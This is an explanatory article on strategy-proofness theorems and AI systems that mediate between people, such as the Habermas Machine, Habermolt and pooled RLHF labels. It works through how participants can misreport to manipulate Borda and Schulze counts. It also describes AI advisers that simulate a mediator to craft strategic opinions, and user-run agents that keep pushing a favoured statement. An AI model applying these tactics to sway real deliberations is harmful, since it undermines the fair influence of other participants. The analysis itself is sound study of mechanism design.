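# Strategy-proofness impossibility theorems and AI systems that mediate between people

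## Strategy-proofness and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A procedure for making group decisions is strategy-proof if no participant can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to procedures that have three or more possible outcomes, leave nothing to chance and allow participants to have any preferences. It shows that such a procedure is strategy-proof only if one fixed person always gets their way.

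The theorem comes from the study of voting, but it applies to anything that takes in the wishes of several people and returns a single result for all of them. AI systems now often do this. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, gives everyday examples: an assistant that helps a family plan a vacation, a language model whose trainers rely on annotators who disagree about which answer is better, and a recommender that has to balance the tastes of millions of users. Such a system is a mediator, meaning that it takes reports from two or more people and produces or proposes one outcome that affects them all.

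### A mediator as a mechanism

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that maps what each person reports or does to an outcome. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a "message center", and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), traces the theory of mechanism design to that work.

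An AI mediator fits the definition. The messages are whatever people type, rate, upload or click, and the rule is the model together with its instructions and the code around it. The definition requires only that a given collection of messages leads to a given outcome, so nobody has to write the rule as a formula or understand how the model computes it.

The people are numbered 1 to n, and X is the set of outcomes. Person i has a true ranking of the outcomes, Pᵢ, and sends the mediator a ranking that may differ from it. The mechanism f turns the n reports into one outcome, which is f(P₁, …, Pₙ) if everyone reports truthfully. The mechanism's domain is the set of preferences it must be able to handle, and the domain is unrestricted when it includes every possible ranking of X for every person.

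Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* defines a mechanism as manipulable if, for at least one combination of rankings, some person does better by their own true ranking when they report a false one and everyone else's report stays the same. A mechanism is strategy-proof if it is not manipulable, so it fails if even one such case exists, however rare or hard to spot.

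The word "manipulation" carries no blame here. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses it as a technical term for reporting one's preferences incorrectly for strategic reasons. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) avoid the usual term for the opposite, "truthtelling", because they do not consider departures from it dishonest. Someone who overstates their dislike of a plan may be responding sensibly to the rule in use.

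A mechanism is dictatorial if one fixed person's report always decides the outcome. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no other feasible outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

### Two people and three plans

Suppose two people ask an assistant to choose among plans A, B and C, and the assistant uses the Borda count. Each person ranks the plans. A plan earns 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place, and the plan with the most points wins. Ties go to the plan that comes first in the alphabet. Person 1's true ranking is A > B > C, and person 2's is B > A > C.

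| Person 1 reports | Person 2 reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C (true) | B > A > C (true) | 3 | 3 | 0 | A, on the tie-break |
| A > B > C (true) | B > C > A | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| A > C > B | B > A > C (true) | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| A > C > B | B > C > A | 2 | 2 | 2 | A, on the tie-break |

With honest reports, A and B tie at 3 points and A wins the tie-break. Person 2 can do better by moving A from second place to last, which voting theorists call burying. A then has one point fewer and B wins, so the Borda count is manipulable.

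If Person 1 expects this, they can bury B in return. All three plans then tie at 2 points, and only the alphabetical tie-break stops C, which both people actually rank last, from winning. An assistant that broke ties at random would pick C one time in three. An assistant built to look for common ground might choose C more often, because C looks like the obvious compromise when neither person has reported it as their last choice. People who really do regard C as an acceptable second choice could have submitted the same two reports, so the assistant can't distinguish the two situations from the reports alone.

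Burying A is also risky. If person 1 had instead reported C > A > B, an honest report from person 2 would have produced a three-way tie and a win for A, while burying A would have made C win. Person 2's best report therefore depends on what person 1 reports, which person 2 has to guess. Strategy-proofness would remove the need to guess. The mediator could then take the reports at face value, and people who are bad at guessing, or unwilling to try, would be at no disadvantage to people who are good at it.

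### The theorem

Voters can manipulate other voting rules in other examples, and in 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that every reasonable rule can be manipulated in some case. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for all significant systems of voting in which chance plays no role. Satterthwaite had reached the same result in a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, without knowing of Gibbard's work. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Satterthwaite could not publish the result as it stood because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's paper, and in 1975 published a version that linked it to Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem on combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

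The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to deterministic rules that assign one outcome to every possible combination of strict rankings by two or more people (an unrestricted domain). Suppose at least three outcomes are attainable, meaning that each wins under some combination of reports. If such a rule is strategy-proof, then it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person's favourite among the attainable outcomes always wins.

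The condition counts only attainable outcomes. A mediator might discuss ten plans with the parties but be built so that it can recommend only two of them. For the purposes of the theorem it has two outcomes, so the result does not hold.

Majority voting between two options with an odd number of voters is strategy-proof. If the other voters split evenly, your vote decides the outcome, so you do best by voting for the option you prefer. Otherwise, your vote changes nothing. The only way to misreport is to vote for the option you like less, which can never help you, and burying a rival is impossible without a third option to rank above it. Requiring two thirds of the vote for one of the options is strategy-proof for the same reason. Some two-option rules are not strategy-proof. Under a rule that chose red only when an odd number of people voted for it, a supporter of red would sometimes have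 to vote against it to make it win.

This escape can fail if the mediator shortlists the two options based on what people told it. A majority vote between them is strategy-proof on its own, but the whole procedure can end in any option that could have made the shortlist. If there are three or more such options, the theorem applies again, and people have a reason to misreport at the shortlisting stage.

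The theorem's conditions do not include efficiency, but Demuynck (2025), in *Lecture 2*, shows that on an unrestricted domain it follows from strategy-proofness and unanimity, the weak requirement that a rule pick an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first. Suppose a strategy-proof, unanimous rule picked b although everyone preferred a. If we move a to the top of every ranking, the set of outcomes below b stays the same for everyone, because a was already above b. A strategy-proof rule must keep picking b after such a change, but a unanimous rule must now pick a. This contradiction means that the rule could not have picked b, so it is efficient. With three or more outcomes on an unrestricted domain, strategy-proofness and unanimity also imply that the rule is dictatorial.

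### Menus, and why the theorem is true

Looking at the procedure from one person's side is the quickest way to see where the dictator comes from. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by varying their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when every person always gets their favourite outcome from their menu, which their own report cannot change.

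The proof takes two lines. If the mechanism is strategy-proof, an honest report does at least as well as any other, so it yields the best item on the menu, which is the list of outcomes the person's possible reports would produce. Conversely, if honesty always yields the best item on the menu, no false report can yield anything better. Gonczarowski and colleagues credit the principle to Peter Hammond in 1979. It became widely known through Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990), which built a new and more direct proof of the impossibility around it. Barberà and Peleg suggested their proof for classroom use.

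In the Borda example, when person 1 reports A > B > C, person 2's menu is A and B, because no report by person 2 can produce C. Person 2 likes B best, but an honest report yields A, so the rule fails the test. Person 1's counter-move of burying B works because it changes person 2's menu to A and C, and person 2 prefers A to C.

Now take two people, any strategy-proof rule with at least three attainable outcomes, and the menu that person 1's report leaves for person 2.

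1. Person 1's favourite, x, is always on that menu. Some pair of reports produces x, since x is attainable. When person 2 makes the report in that pair, x is on person 1's menu, and by the menu principle person 1 gets it. So person 2 has a report that brings x about. One consequence is that two people with the same favourite always get it.

2. The menu depends only on which outcome person 1 puts first. Suppose the rankings P and Q both put x first, but z is on person 2's menu after P and missing after Q. Let person 2 rank z first and x second. Then P leads to z and Q leads to x, and a person 1 whose true ranking is P gains by reporting Q.

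3. The menu holds either x alone or every attainable outcome. Suppose it held x and y but lacked z. Let person 1 rank x first and z above y, and let person 2 rank z first and y second. Person 2 gets y. Had person 1 pretended to like z best, both reports would have put z on top and z would have won, which person 1 prefers to y.

4. The answer is the same whichever outcome person 1 puts first. Suppose that naming x leaves only x on the menu while naming y leaves everything. Let person 1's true ranking be y, then x, then some third outcome z, and let person 2 like z best. Honesty gives person 1 z, and naming x gives them x.

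Two possibilities remain. If person 1's report always shrinks the menu to person 1's favourite, person 1 is a dictator. If it always leaves everything on the menu, person 2 picks freely and is the dictator.

The proof needs at least three outcomes because steps 3 and 4 both use a third outcome, z. With only x and y available, a rule can leave the second person only x if the first names x, and both outcomes if the first names y. Under this rule, y wins only if both people want it. Each person can veto y, so neither is a dictator, and neither can gain by lying.

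Demuynck proves the theorem for larger groups by induction. If persons 1 and 2 always submit identical rankings, a rule for n people becomes a rule for n − 1. The smaller rule is still strategy-proof and unanimous, so by the induction hypothesis it has a dictator. Demuynck then uses some further steps to identify the dictator in the original group.

The impossibility result holds even when preferences are more restricted than the original proof assumes. Barberà and Peleg proved that every nondictatorial rule with more than two attainable outcomes is manipulable, even if the mechanism only has to handle continuous preferences. This restriction is realistic when the outcomes lie on a continuum, such as budget splits or versions of a clause that vary in strictness, because people who like one outcome will usually also like the outcomes very close to it.

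Menus can also help explain strategy-proof mechanisms to participants. People often misreport even when misreporting cannot help them, perhaps because they do not see that it cannot. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore propose describing a strategy-proof mechanism to each participant in two steps: the others' reports determine your menu, and you get whatever you ranked highest on it. The same idea suggests a test for AI mediators. An auditor can hold the other parties' messages fixed, rerun the system on many variants of one party's message, and check whether the honest variant got that party the best result. Because the auditor can never try every variant of a free-text message, the test can expose a failure but cannot rule one out.

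### Conversation, more questions and cleverer models

Gibbard's paper is relevant to AI mediators even though hardly any of them ask people to rank listed options. People explain themselves in their own words, the system asks follow-up questions, and the outcome may be a text that no one had in mind at the start. The paper derives its theorem on voting from a more general result that is not limited to rankings.

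The general result concerns game forms, which give each person a set of strategies of any kind and attach an outcome to every combination of strategies. A strategy is dominant for a person if it serves their wishes at least as well as any alternative would, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that a game form with three or more attainable outcomes must be dictatorial if it guarantees everyone a dominant strategy for any wishes they might have.

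This version applies even when voting strategically doesn't require lying, as in approval voting. Three people each approve as many plans as they like, the plan with the most approvals wins, and ties again go to the alphabetically first. Person 1 ranks A > B > C. If one of the others approves only B and the other approves A and B, person 1 must approve A but not B, so that A and B tie with two approvals each and A wins. If one of the others approves only C and the other approves B and C, A cannot win, and person 1 must also approve B to keep C from winning. Both ballots are consistent with person 1's true ranking, but no ballot is best in both cases, so person 1 has to guess how the others will vote.

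A conversation with an AI system is a game form too. A strategy is a complete plan for what to say at each point, given everything said so far. Asking more questions enlarges the set of plans, but the theorem holds for sets of any size. The system could also ask how strongly people feel, but *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) proves that voting rules that use intensities cannot be strategy-proof either. If anything, such rules give people more ways to exaggerate. A more capable model is a different function from strategies to outcomes, and the theorem covers all such functions.

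The revelation principle links conversations to rankings, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also attributes its first version to Gibbard's 1973 paper. Suppose a conversational mediator gave everyone a dominant strategy, so that for each set of wishes there was one best way of talking to it. We could then build a simpler mediator that asks each person for a ranking, simulates the conversation using the best way of talking for that ranking, and returns the result. People would do best to report their true rankings, because a false ranking would make the system simulate a conversation in pursuit of the wrong goals. Vlek's slides on the paper, *Allan Gibbard*, write this construction as v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)), where g is the game form and σᵢ(Pᵢ) is person i's dominant strategy when their ranking is Pᵢ. The new rule v can reach every outcome that g can, since people who all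 want the same reachable outcome will get it by playing their dominant strategies. So v is a strategy-proof rule on rankings with three or more attainable outcomes, which means it must have a dictator, and the same person must have been the dictator of the original conversation.

Economists later extended the principle from dominant strategies to equilibrium, where each person's strategy only has to be best given what they expect the others to do. But *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that, for one standard notion of equilibrium, richer communication can sometimes achieve outcomes that honest direct reporting cannot. The counterexamples require several people who both hold private information and take their own actions over several stages. The principle still holds when people only have private information about what they want, as is usual with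 a mediator. The counterexamples also don't affect the previous paragraph's argument about dominant strategies.

Conversation can still do a lot of good by bringing up options that nobody had listed, clearing up misunderstandings, or changing what people want. The theorem doesn't address these benefits because it takes preferences and options as given. It implies only that a longer or cleverer exchange won't make honesty the best policy for everyone.

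### A mediator that already has the answers

All of this concerns systems that have to ask people for their preferences. An assistant with access to years of someone's email, purchases and conversations might predict their ranking of A, B and C quite accurately without asking, and a mediator that could do this for both people would seem not to need reports.

The objection is correct in its pure form. If the mediator gathers all its information before anyone knows a decision is coming, and nothing anyone does afterwards can alter that information, then each person's menu contains exactly one item, and nobody can gain by misreporting because nobody reports anything. The domain has shrunk to a single ranking per person, so the theorem's assumption of an unrestricted domain fails, and the mediator can choose an outcome that is both efficient and fair.

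The case is hard to keep pure for long. Predictions rest on records of what people did, and once people learn that a mediator reads those records, they can use their actions to send it messages. The result is again a game form, but with a larger set of strategies, which now includes how a person writes to colleagues all year. *Aggregation* lists strategic behaviour among the reasons choices can fail to reveal preferences, and applies the point to people who label training data, who may give certain patterns of answers if they believe those patterns lead to better outcomes for them.

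Predictions can also be wrong when nobody is acting strategically. The same chapter describes a smart pantry that sees a user take Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers a preference for Doritos, when the user would rather eat something healthier and is giving in to habit. That user will want to correct the record. If the mediator accepts corrections, a correction is a report, so the menu has more than one item again and a person can "correct" a prediction that was right. If it refuses them, it stays strategy-proof by overruling people about their own wishes, which most people would not find worthwhile in any dispute they cared about.

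Partial knowledge of people's preferences weakens the theorem only if it rules out some rankings with certainty, and the result on continuous preferences shows that the impossibility can hold even when a very large set of rankings is ruled out. Knowing that a ranking is improbable does not rule it out, because a person may still hold it and the mechanism must respond if they do. Good predictions may still reduce how often people can gain by lying, or how much they gain, which is useful but weaker than strategy-proofness.

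### What a designer can relax

A designer can avoid the impossibility by relaxing one of its assumptions. One option is to restrict the preferences people may have. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that if outcomes lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a single favourite point, choosing the median of the favourite points is strategy-proof. The mediator can also draw one person at random and do what that person most prefers. Where money can change hands, the mediator can charge each party for the effect that their report has on the others. A designer may also settle for approximate strategy-proofness, under which no one can gain more than a stated small amount, epsilon, by misreporting. Giving up efficiency helps only if the designer fixes two options in advance and keeps to them even when everyone would prefer a third.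 A designer who gives up equal treatment can name one person whose wishes will prevail.

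## An AI that drafts a group's shared statement

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts a statement that a small group can endorse on a disputed question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Its designers named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system is one of the easier AI mediators to analyse because it chooses between drafts by holding elections, some among simulated voters.

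### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure. The participants, usually five, never talk to each other. For each question they go through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate statements.
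3. A smaller model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the sixteen drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by a voting rule called the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several statements to show.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves. A Schulze count of these real ballots selects the initial group statement.
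6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The models draft and select again, now with the opinions, the initial winner and the critiques as input, and the participants rank the revised statements.
7. Everyone says whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one.

The system uses the Schulze method twice, once on predicted rankings and once on real ones. According to *habermas machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement, the designers chose the method because they considered it robust to strategic voting and because near-identical drafts do not split the vote under it.

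An earlier version of the system scored drafts by combining the predicted strength of each person's approval. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that this may reward exaggeration. Rankings prevent this kind of exaggeration because they don't record how strongly a person approves of a draft.

### What the trials measured

The trial comparing the machine with human mediators had 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The others compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This comparison had no critique stage, and the mediators were not professionals.

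In three further cohorts, 1,692 participants in 349 groups went through the full procedure. They preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of comparisons. In the first of these cohorts, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, produced results similar to those of the main cohorts.

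These results measure endorsement and give little evidence about incentives. Participants had little reason to misreport, because the statements were not binding and only the human mediators could earn a bonus. Tessler and Bakker's team says one fault of face-to-face debate is that some people adopt extreme views to gain more influence. The trials did not test whether people would do the same in a private text box if the result mattered to them. The team says fair use requires participants who are willing to contribute in good faith.

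### The Schulze method, and how to manipulate it

The Wikimedia Foundation, the Debian project and Sweden's Pirate Party have all used the Schulze method. For every pair of candidates, it counts how many voters prefer each. A candidate that beats every rival head to head wins. If there is no such candidate because the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest number of voters on the winning side of any victory in it. Candidate A ranks above candidate B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

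Suppose five people are choosing between drafts X, Y and Z. Ana and Ben rank them X > Y > Z, Carla Z > X > Y, Dan Y > Z > X, and Eva Y > X > Z. The table shows the head-to-head results when everyone is honest and when Eva instead moves X to the bottom of her ranking.

| Contest | Everyone honest | Eva reports Y > Z > X |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| Y against Z | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| X against Z | 3–2 | 2–3 |

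With honest ballots, X beats both rivals and wins. Eva's false ballot reverses the contest between X and Z, which creates a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. X beats Y directly with 3 votes. Y's chain to X through Z also has a strength of 3, the number of votes in its narrowest victory, so X and Y are level. X and Z are also level, at 3 each. But Y beats Z directly with 4 votes, while the chain from Z back to Y has a strength of only 3, so Z is eliminated and X and Y tie.

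If a coin toss breaks the tie, Eva now has an even chance of getting her favourite, and otherwise she gets X, which she would have got anyway. A rule that always breaks ties in favour of X would stop her here. But in a group where X and Y had swapped places, the same rule would make whoever used her trick certain to get their favourite.

Burying X can backfire, as burying could under the Borda count. If Ana had put Z second, the same false ballot would have led to a three-way tie, and Z, which Eva likes least, might have won.

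### Misreporting in the ranking, the opinion or the critique

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies most directly to the ranking step. Participants usually see four statements and may rank them in any order, and no single person's ballot always decides the winner, so a deterministic count must be manipulable in some cases. The designers kept equal treatment and efficiency. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) shows that the Schulze method is efficient among the drafts on the ballot, but the method cannot select a better draft that nobody wrote.

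A false opinion works less directly, because the participant cannot fill in the simulated ballot herself. Eva would have to write something that led the reward model to predict Y > Z > X, perhaps by attacking the main idea in X. But the drafting model also reads her opinion before it writes anything, so changing the opinion changes which candidates exist. Her menu therefore extends beyond a fixed list of drafts to include statements that the model would write only if she sent it a particular text.

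Tessler and Bakker's team placed every opinion and group statement from the trial on a numerical axis running from "disagree" to "agree", and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of that group's opinions. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and minorities made up 29% of the participants on average. On this axis, the statements therefore behaved much like an average of what people wrote, so a participant may be able to pull a statement toward their own view by exaggerating it. For example, if one person's ideal is at 0 and another's is at 6, an equal average is 3, but the second person can move it to exactly 6 by claiming an ideal of 12.

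It is uncertain how well exaggerating an opinion would work on the real system. The weights describe sincere texts and may not hold for exaggerated ones. A draft that leaned too far towards one person would also tend to do badly on the other four simulated ballots, so an exaggerated opinion might widen the range of drafts without changing the winner.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) has the same gap. It models a mediator that merges coalitions around compromise texts, and it assumes that the mediator has access to everyone's ideal point, perhaps because people have volunteered it. But people who understood that the mediator takes weighted averages would have a reason to misreport their ideal point.

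Both models also take critiques as input, so a critique changes the predicted ballots and the drafts at once. Critiques seem to affect the result considerably. In the revised statements the minority's weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36, and in a separate experiment groups preferred revisions by a machine that had been given their critiques to revisions by one that had not. This helps people with a real objection, but it also gives someone who is content with the initial statement a reason to feign one, since the revision would otherwise respond only to other people's complaints.

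Even the first-round ranking has some influence on later candidates, because everyone critiques the winning draft and the model then revises it. A participant might rank a weak draft highly in the hope of a more favourable rewrite.

Independence of clones, the property that governs how the Schulze method treats near-identical candidates, protects against only part of this. It stops ten versions of a popular compromise from splitting their supporters and letting an unpopular draft through. It does not settle which of the ten should win, and people writing a text together are often fighting over the wording. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, examine a stricter requirement, under which the choice between clones must also follow the voters' preferences among them. Most of the common clone-independent rules they examined do not meet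 it.

### Habermolt: personal agents and a count that stays open

In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions and cast their own final ballots. Low, Duys and colleagues built a public website, Habermolt, where personal AI agents do both, and studied it in *HABERMOLT* (2026). An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join deliberations at regular intervals without asking the user. In a deliberation, it can write an opinion for the user, read everyone else's opinions, propose a candidate statement and rank all the candidates. The Schulze method picks the current winner from the agents' rankings. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

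Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time rather than in rounds, and any edit triggers a new count. A deliberation ends only if its creator closes it. The purpose of this design is to let users correct an agent that has misrepresented them. The design also removes much of the guesswork that made Eva's false ballot risky, because the site shows the current winner and how the agents' rankings are distributed.

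Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva are using such a system. Eva sees that X leads Z by a single vote, moves X to the bottom of her ranking, and gets the tie she wanted between X and Y. Carla, whose true ranking is Z > X > Y, sees that Y, her least favourite draft, might now win, so she moves X above Z. Three of the five rankings then have X first, so X wins outright, and nobody can get a better result by editing their ranking again. X would also have won if everyone had ranked the drafts honestly, but now two of the five rankings are false and none has Z first.

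If the creator had closed the deliberation just after Eva's edit, the result would have been the tie. Open revision gives an advantage to whoever edits last, and it lets the creator close the deliberation when a statement they favour is ahead. Studies of iterative voting, where people may change their ballots after seeing a provisional winner, usually let the changes continue until nobody wants to make another, but Habermolt has no such stopping rule.

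New statements create another timing problem. Habermolt's version of the Schulze method needs complete rankings, so the site inserts each new statement at the median rank of every existing ranking until the agents next revise them. Low and colleagues call this starting position unbiased, but in a small, divided group it can be enough to win. If a new draft W enters the five honest rankings in second place, behind each person's favourite, it beats X 3–2, Y 3–2 and Z 4–1, and so leads before anyone has judged it. This is less likely in a large pool of statements, where any statement that a majority ranks in the top half will beat the new one head to head.

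The design does make lying riskier in one way, because an agent uses the same memory in every deliberation it joins. If a user adds a false view to that memory to win one argument, the agent may repeat it in others. Users can avoid this by editing only the opinion or the ranking.

Few people have used these openings so far, for good or ill. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, 8 had ever revised one, and no agent had more than one ranking on record in any deliberation. Low and colleagues had worried that agents which both write and rank statements would write statements designed to win. But when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement, two AI judges rated the live system's statements the most representative.

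That result comes mostly from agents instructed to be sincere. The site's own prompts tell an agent to rank statements by how well they match its user's values. But users can also connect agents they run themselves, with any model and instructions. The counting method does not penalise an agent instructed to get its user's favourite statement into first place and keep it there, and such an agent could keep checking the ranking for longer than a person would.

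### Is manipulation too hard, or too rare, to matter?

The theorem guarantees that opportunities for manipulation exist, but they may be rare or hard to find. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick argued that the difficulty of finding them could protect a vote in practice. They described a rule under which a computer can find the winner quickly, but working out a successful false ballot is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

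A well-known weakness of this defence is that NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so manipulation may still be easy on most of the ballots that people cast. NP-completeness also concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of candidates, and a voter choosing between four statements has only 24 possible rankings to try. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick themselves showed that many standard rules are easy to manipulate.

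Other researchers studied how often voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved a quantitative version of the theorem for three candidates, covering rules that treat all candidates alike and are not close to being dictatorial. They showed that if every combination of rankings is equally likely, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of gaining. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later extended the result to three or more candidates and to rules that favour some candidates over others. They showed that for any rule far from every non-manipulable rule, the share of ballot combinations that someone can manipulate shrinks at most polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow.

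These results are a serious problem for the hardness defence, because a manipulator who misreports their opinions at random will sometimes succeed without solving any hard problem. But the results assume that opinions are uniformly random. In practice, people who agree about one draft tend to agree about others, which can make close contests and cycles much rarer.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to each cast one strategic ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and only a little information about everyone else's, such as which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. They tested eight voting methods and generated voters' preferences in three ways.

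When preferences were random or scattered around a common ranking, sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate all eight methods profitably, given only the pairwise majorities. The eight include Nanson's method, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The size of the gain varied greatly between methods, and the Borda count was among the easiest to manipulate. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred closer candidates, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating Nanson's method, Minimax or Split Cycle.

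Holliday and colleagues did not test the Schulze method. It always chooses from among Split Cycle's winners, which is mildly encouraging. But so does Stable Voting, which was noticeably easier to manipulate with 10 voters than with 11. The safest reading is that the structure of a group's opinions and the information available to a manipulator matter more than how hard a manipulation is to compute.

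The size of the group matters too. As Holliday and colleagues note, a single voter can almost never change the result of an election with thousands of voters, but the Habermas Machine's groups have five members. Larger deliberations might not dilute each person's influence as much as one would expect. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then looking for agreement among the tables in each cluster, and finally between the clusters. Each person would again be voting in a group of ten, though their table's statement would still have to prevail in two more rounds. A well-placed argument in an opinion can also get into a draft regardless of how many people take part.

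### When everyone has an AI adviser

A participant who wants to misreport faces three difficulties: finding the best false ballot, guessing what the others will report, and predicting how the models will respond to a piece of text. A language model that advises the participant removes the first difficulty, since any computer can check 24 rankings.

It also helps a lot with predicting the models' responses. The Habermas Machine's team published their training data, and Tessler and colleagues note that one could build a similar system out of ordinary chatbots. An adviser could build such a copy, feed it a guess at the other participants' opinions, try a few hundred versions of its client's opinion, and recommend the one that led to the best statement for the client. Few people would have the patience to do this by hand. The advice would be imperfect because the copy would not match the original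 exactly, but it would still be useful if following it gave the client better results on average than stating an honest opinion.

The remaining obstacle to manipulation is uncertainty about the other people's views. An adviser can make an educated guess about strangers' views on the minimum wage, and the neural network experiments show that a rough picture of the majorities is sometimes enough to manipulate successfully and sometimes not. A private, simultaneous vote preserves this uncertainty, while a system like Habermolt removes most of it because agents can read all the opinions and revise at any time. Designers who rely on manipulation being difficult should therefore worry less about the complexity of the voting rule and more about what participants can see before they commit.

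Holliday and colleagues list as an open question what happens when all the participants have advisers. The advisers' effects might cancel out, as Eva's and Carla's edits did, or the group might end up with a statement that hardly anyone wanted. In the meantime, people with better advisers would have more influence, which is a fairness problem.

No known study examines strategic behaviour by participants in AI-mediated deliberation. Tessler and colleagues state that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, that some people may learn to manipulate it through repeated use, and that researchers still need to work out what rational strategic behaviour would look like. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) makes resistance to manipulation a design requirement for such systems, but one of its proposed safeguards creates a new incentive to manipulate. Participants could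 challenge a draft three times per round, and people whose views belong to a small cluster would get up to two extra challenges, so anyone who wanted more could write an opinion that looked unusual.

Researchers could run a basic experiment without much difficulty. They could pay some participants according to how close the final statement came to a position assigned to them in advance, ask others to be sincere, and compare the results with and without an AI adviser.

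Until someone runs it, the main protection against lying is that little depends on these statements. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the statements should be used to discover what a group thinks and never as binding decisions. Their reasons are mainly democratic, but following their advice also reduces the incentive to lie. The advice is hard to reconcile with the uses that the Habermas Machine's designers have suggested, such as contracts, legislation and diplomatic negotiations, where people have strong reasons to choose their words strategically.

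## Training one model on many people's preferences

The Habermas Machine gathers new opinions for every question. A general-purpose chatbot serves millions of people with the same trained behaviour, much of which its developers set in advance through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response. Further training then makes the chatbot produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the labelers actually want different things, their labels work as votes on how the chatbot behaves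 for everyone.

### Pooled labels act like a Borda count

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeler prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r(y) is the score given to response y, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large difference into nearly 100%. Training searches for the scores that make the labelers' choices most likely.

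Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which scores emerge when people with different preferences supply the labels and the reward model has no record of who supplied which. They proved that the scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. A response's Borda count here is the share of labelers who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, every response y satisfies

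average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where P(y beats z) is the share of labelers who prefer y to z. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score at all.

Pooled RLHF can therefore be manipulated in the same way as the Borda count. Suppose the two people from the earlier Borda example, with rankings A > B > C and B > A > C, label three responses. If both are honest, A and B each win 75% of their comparisons. If the second person falsely marks C as better than A, A drops to 50% while B stays at 75%, and the chatbot learns to favour B.

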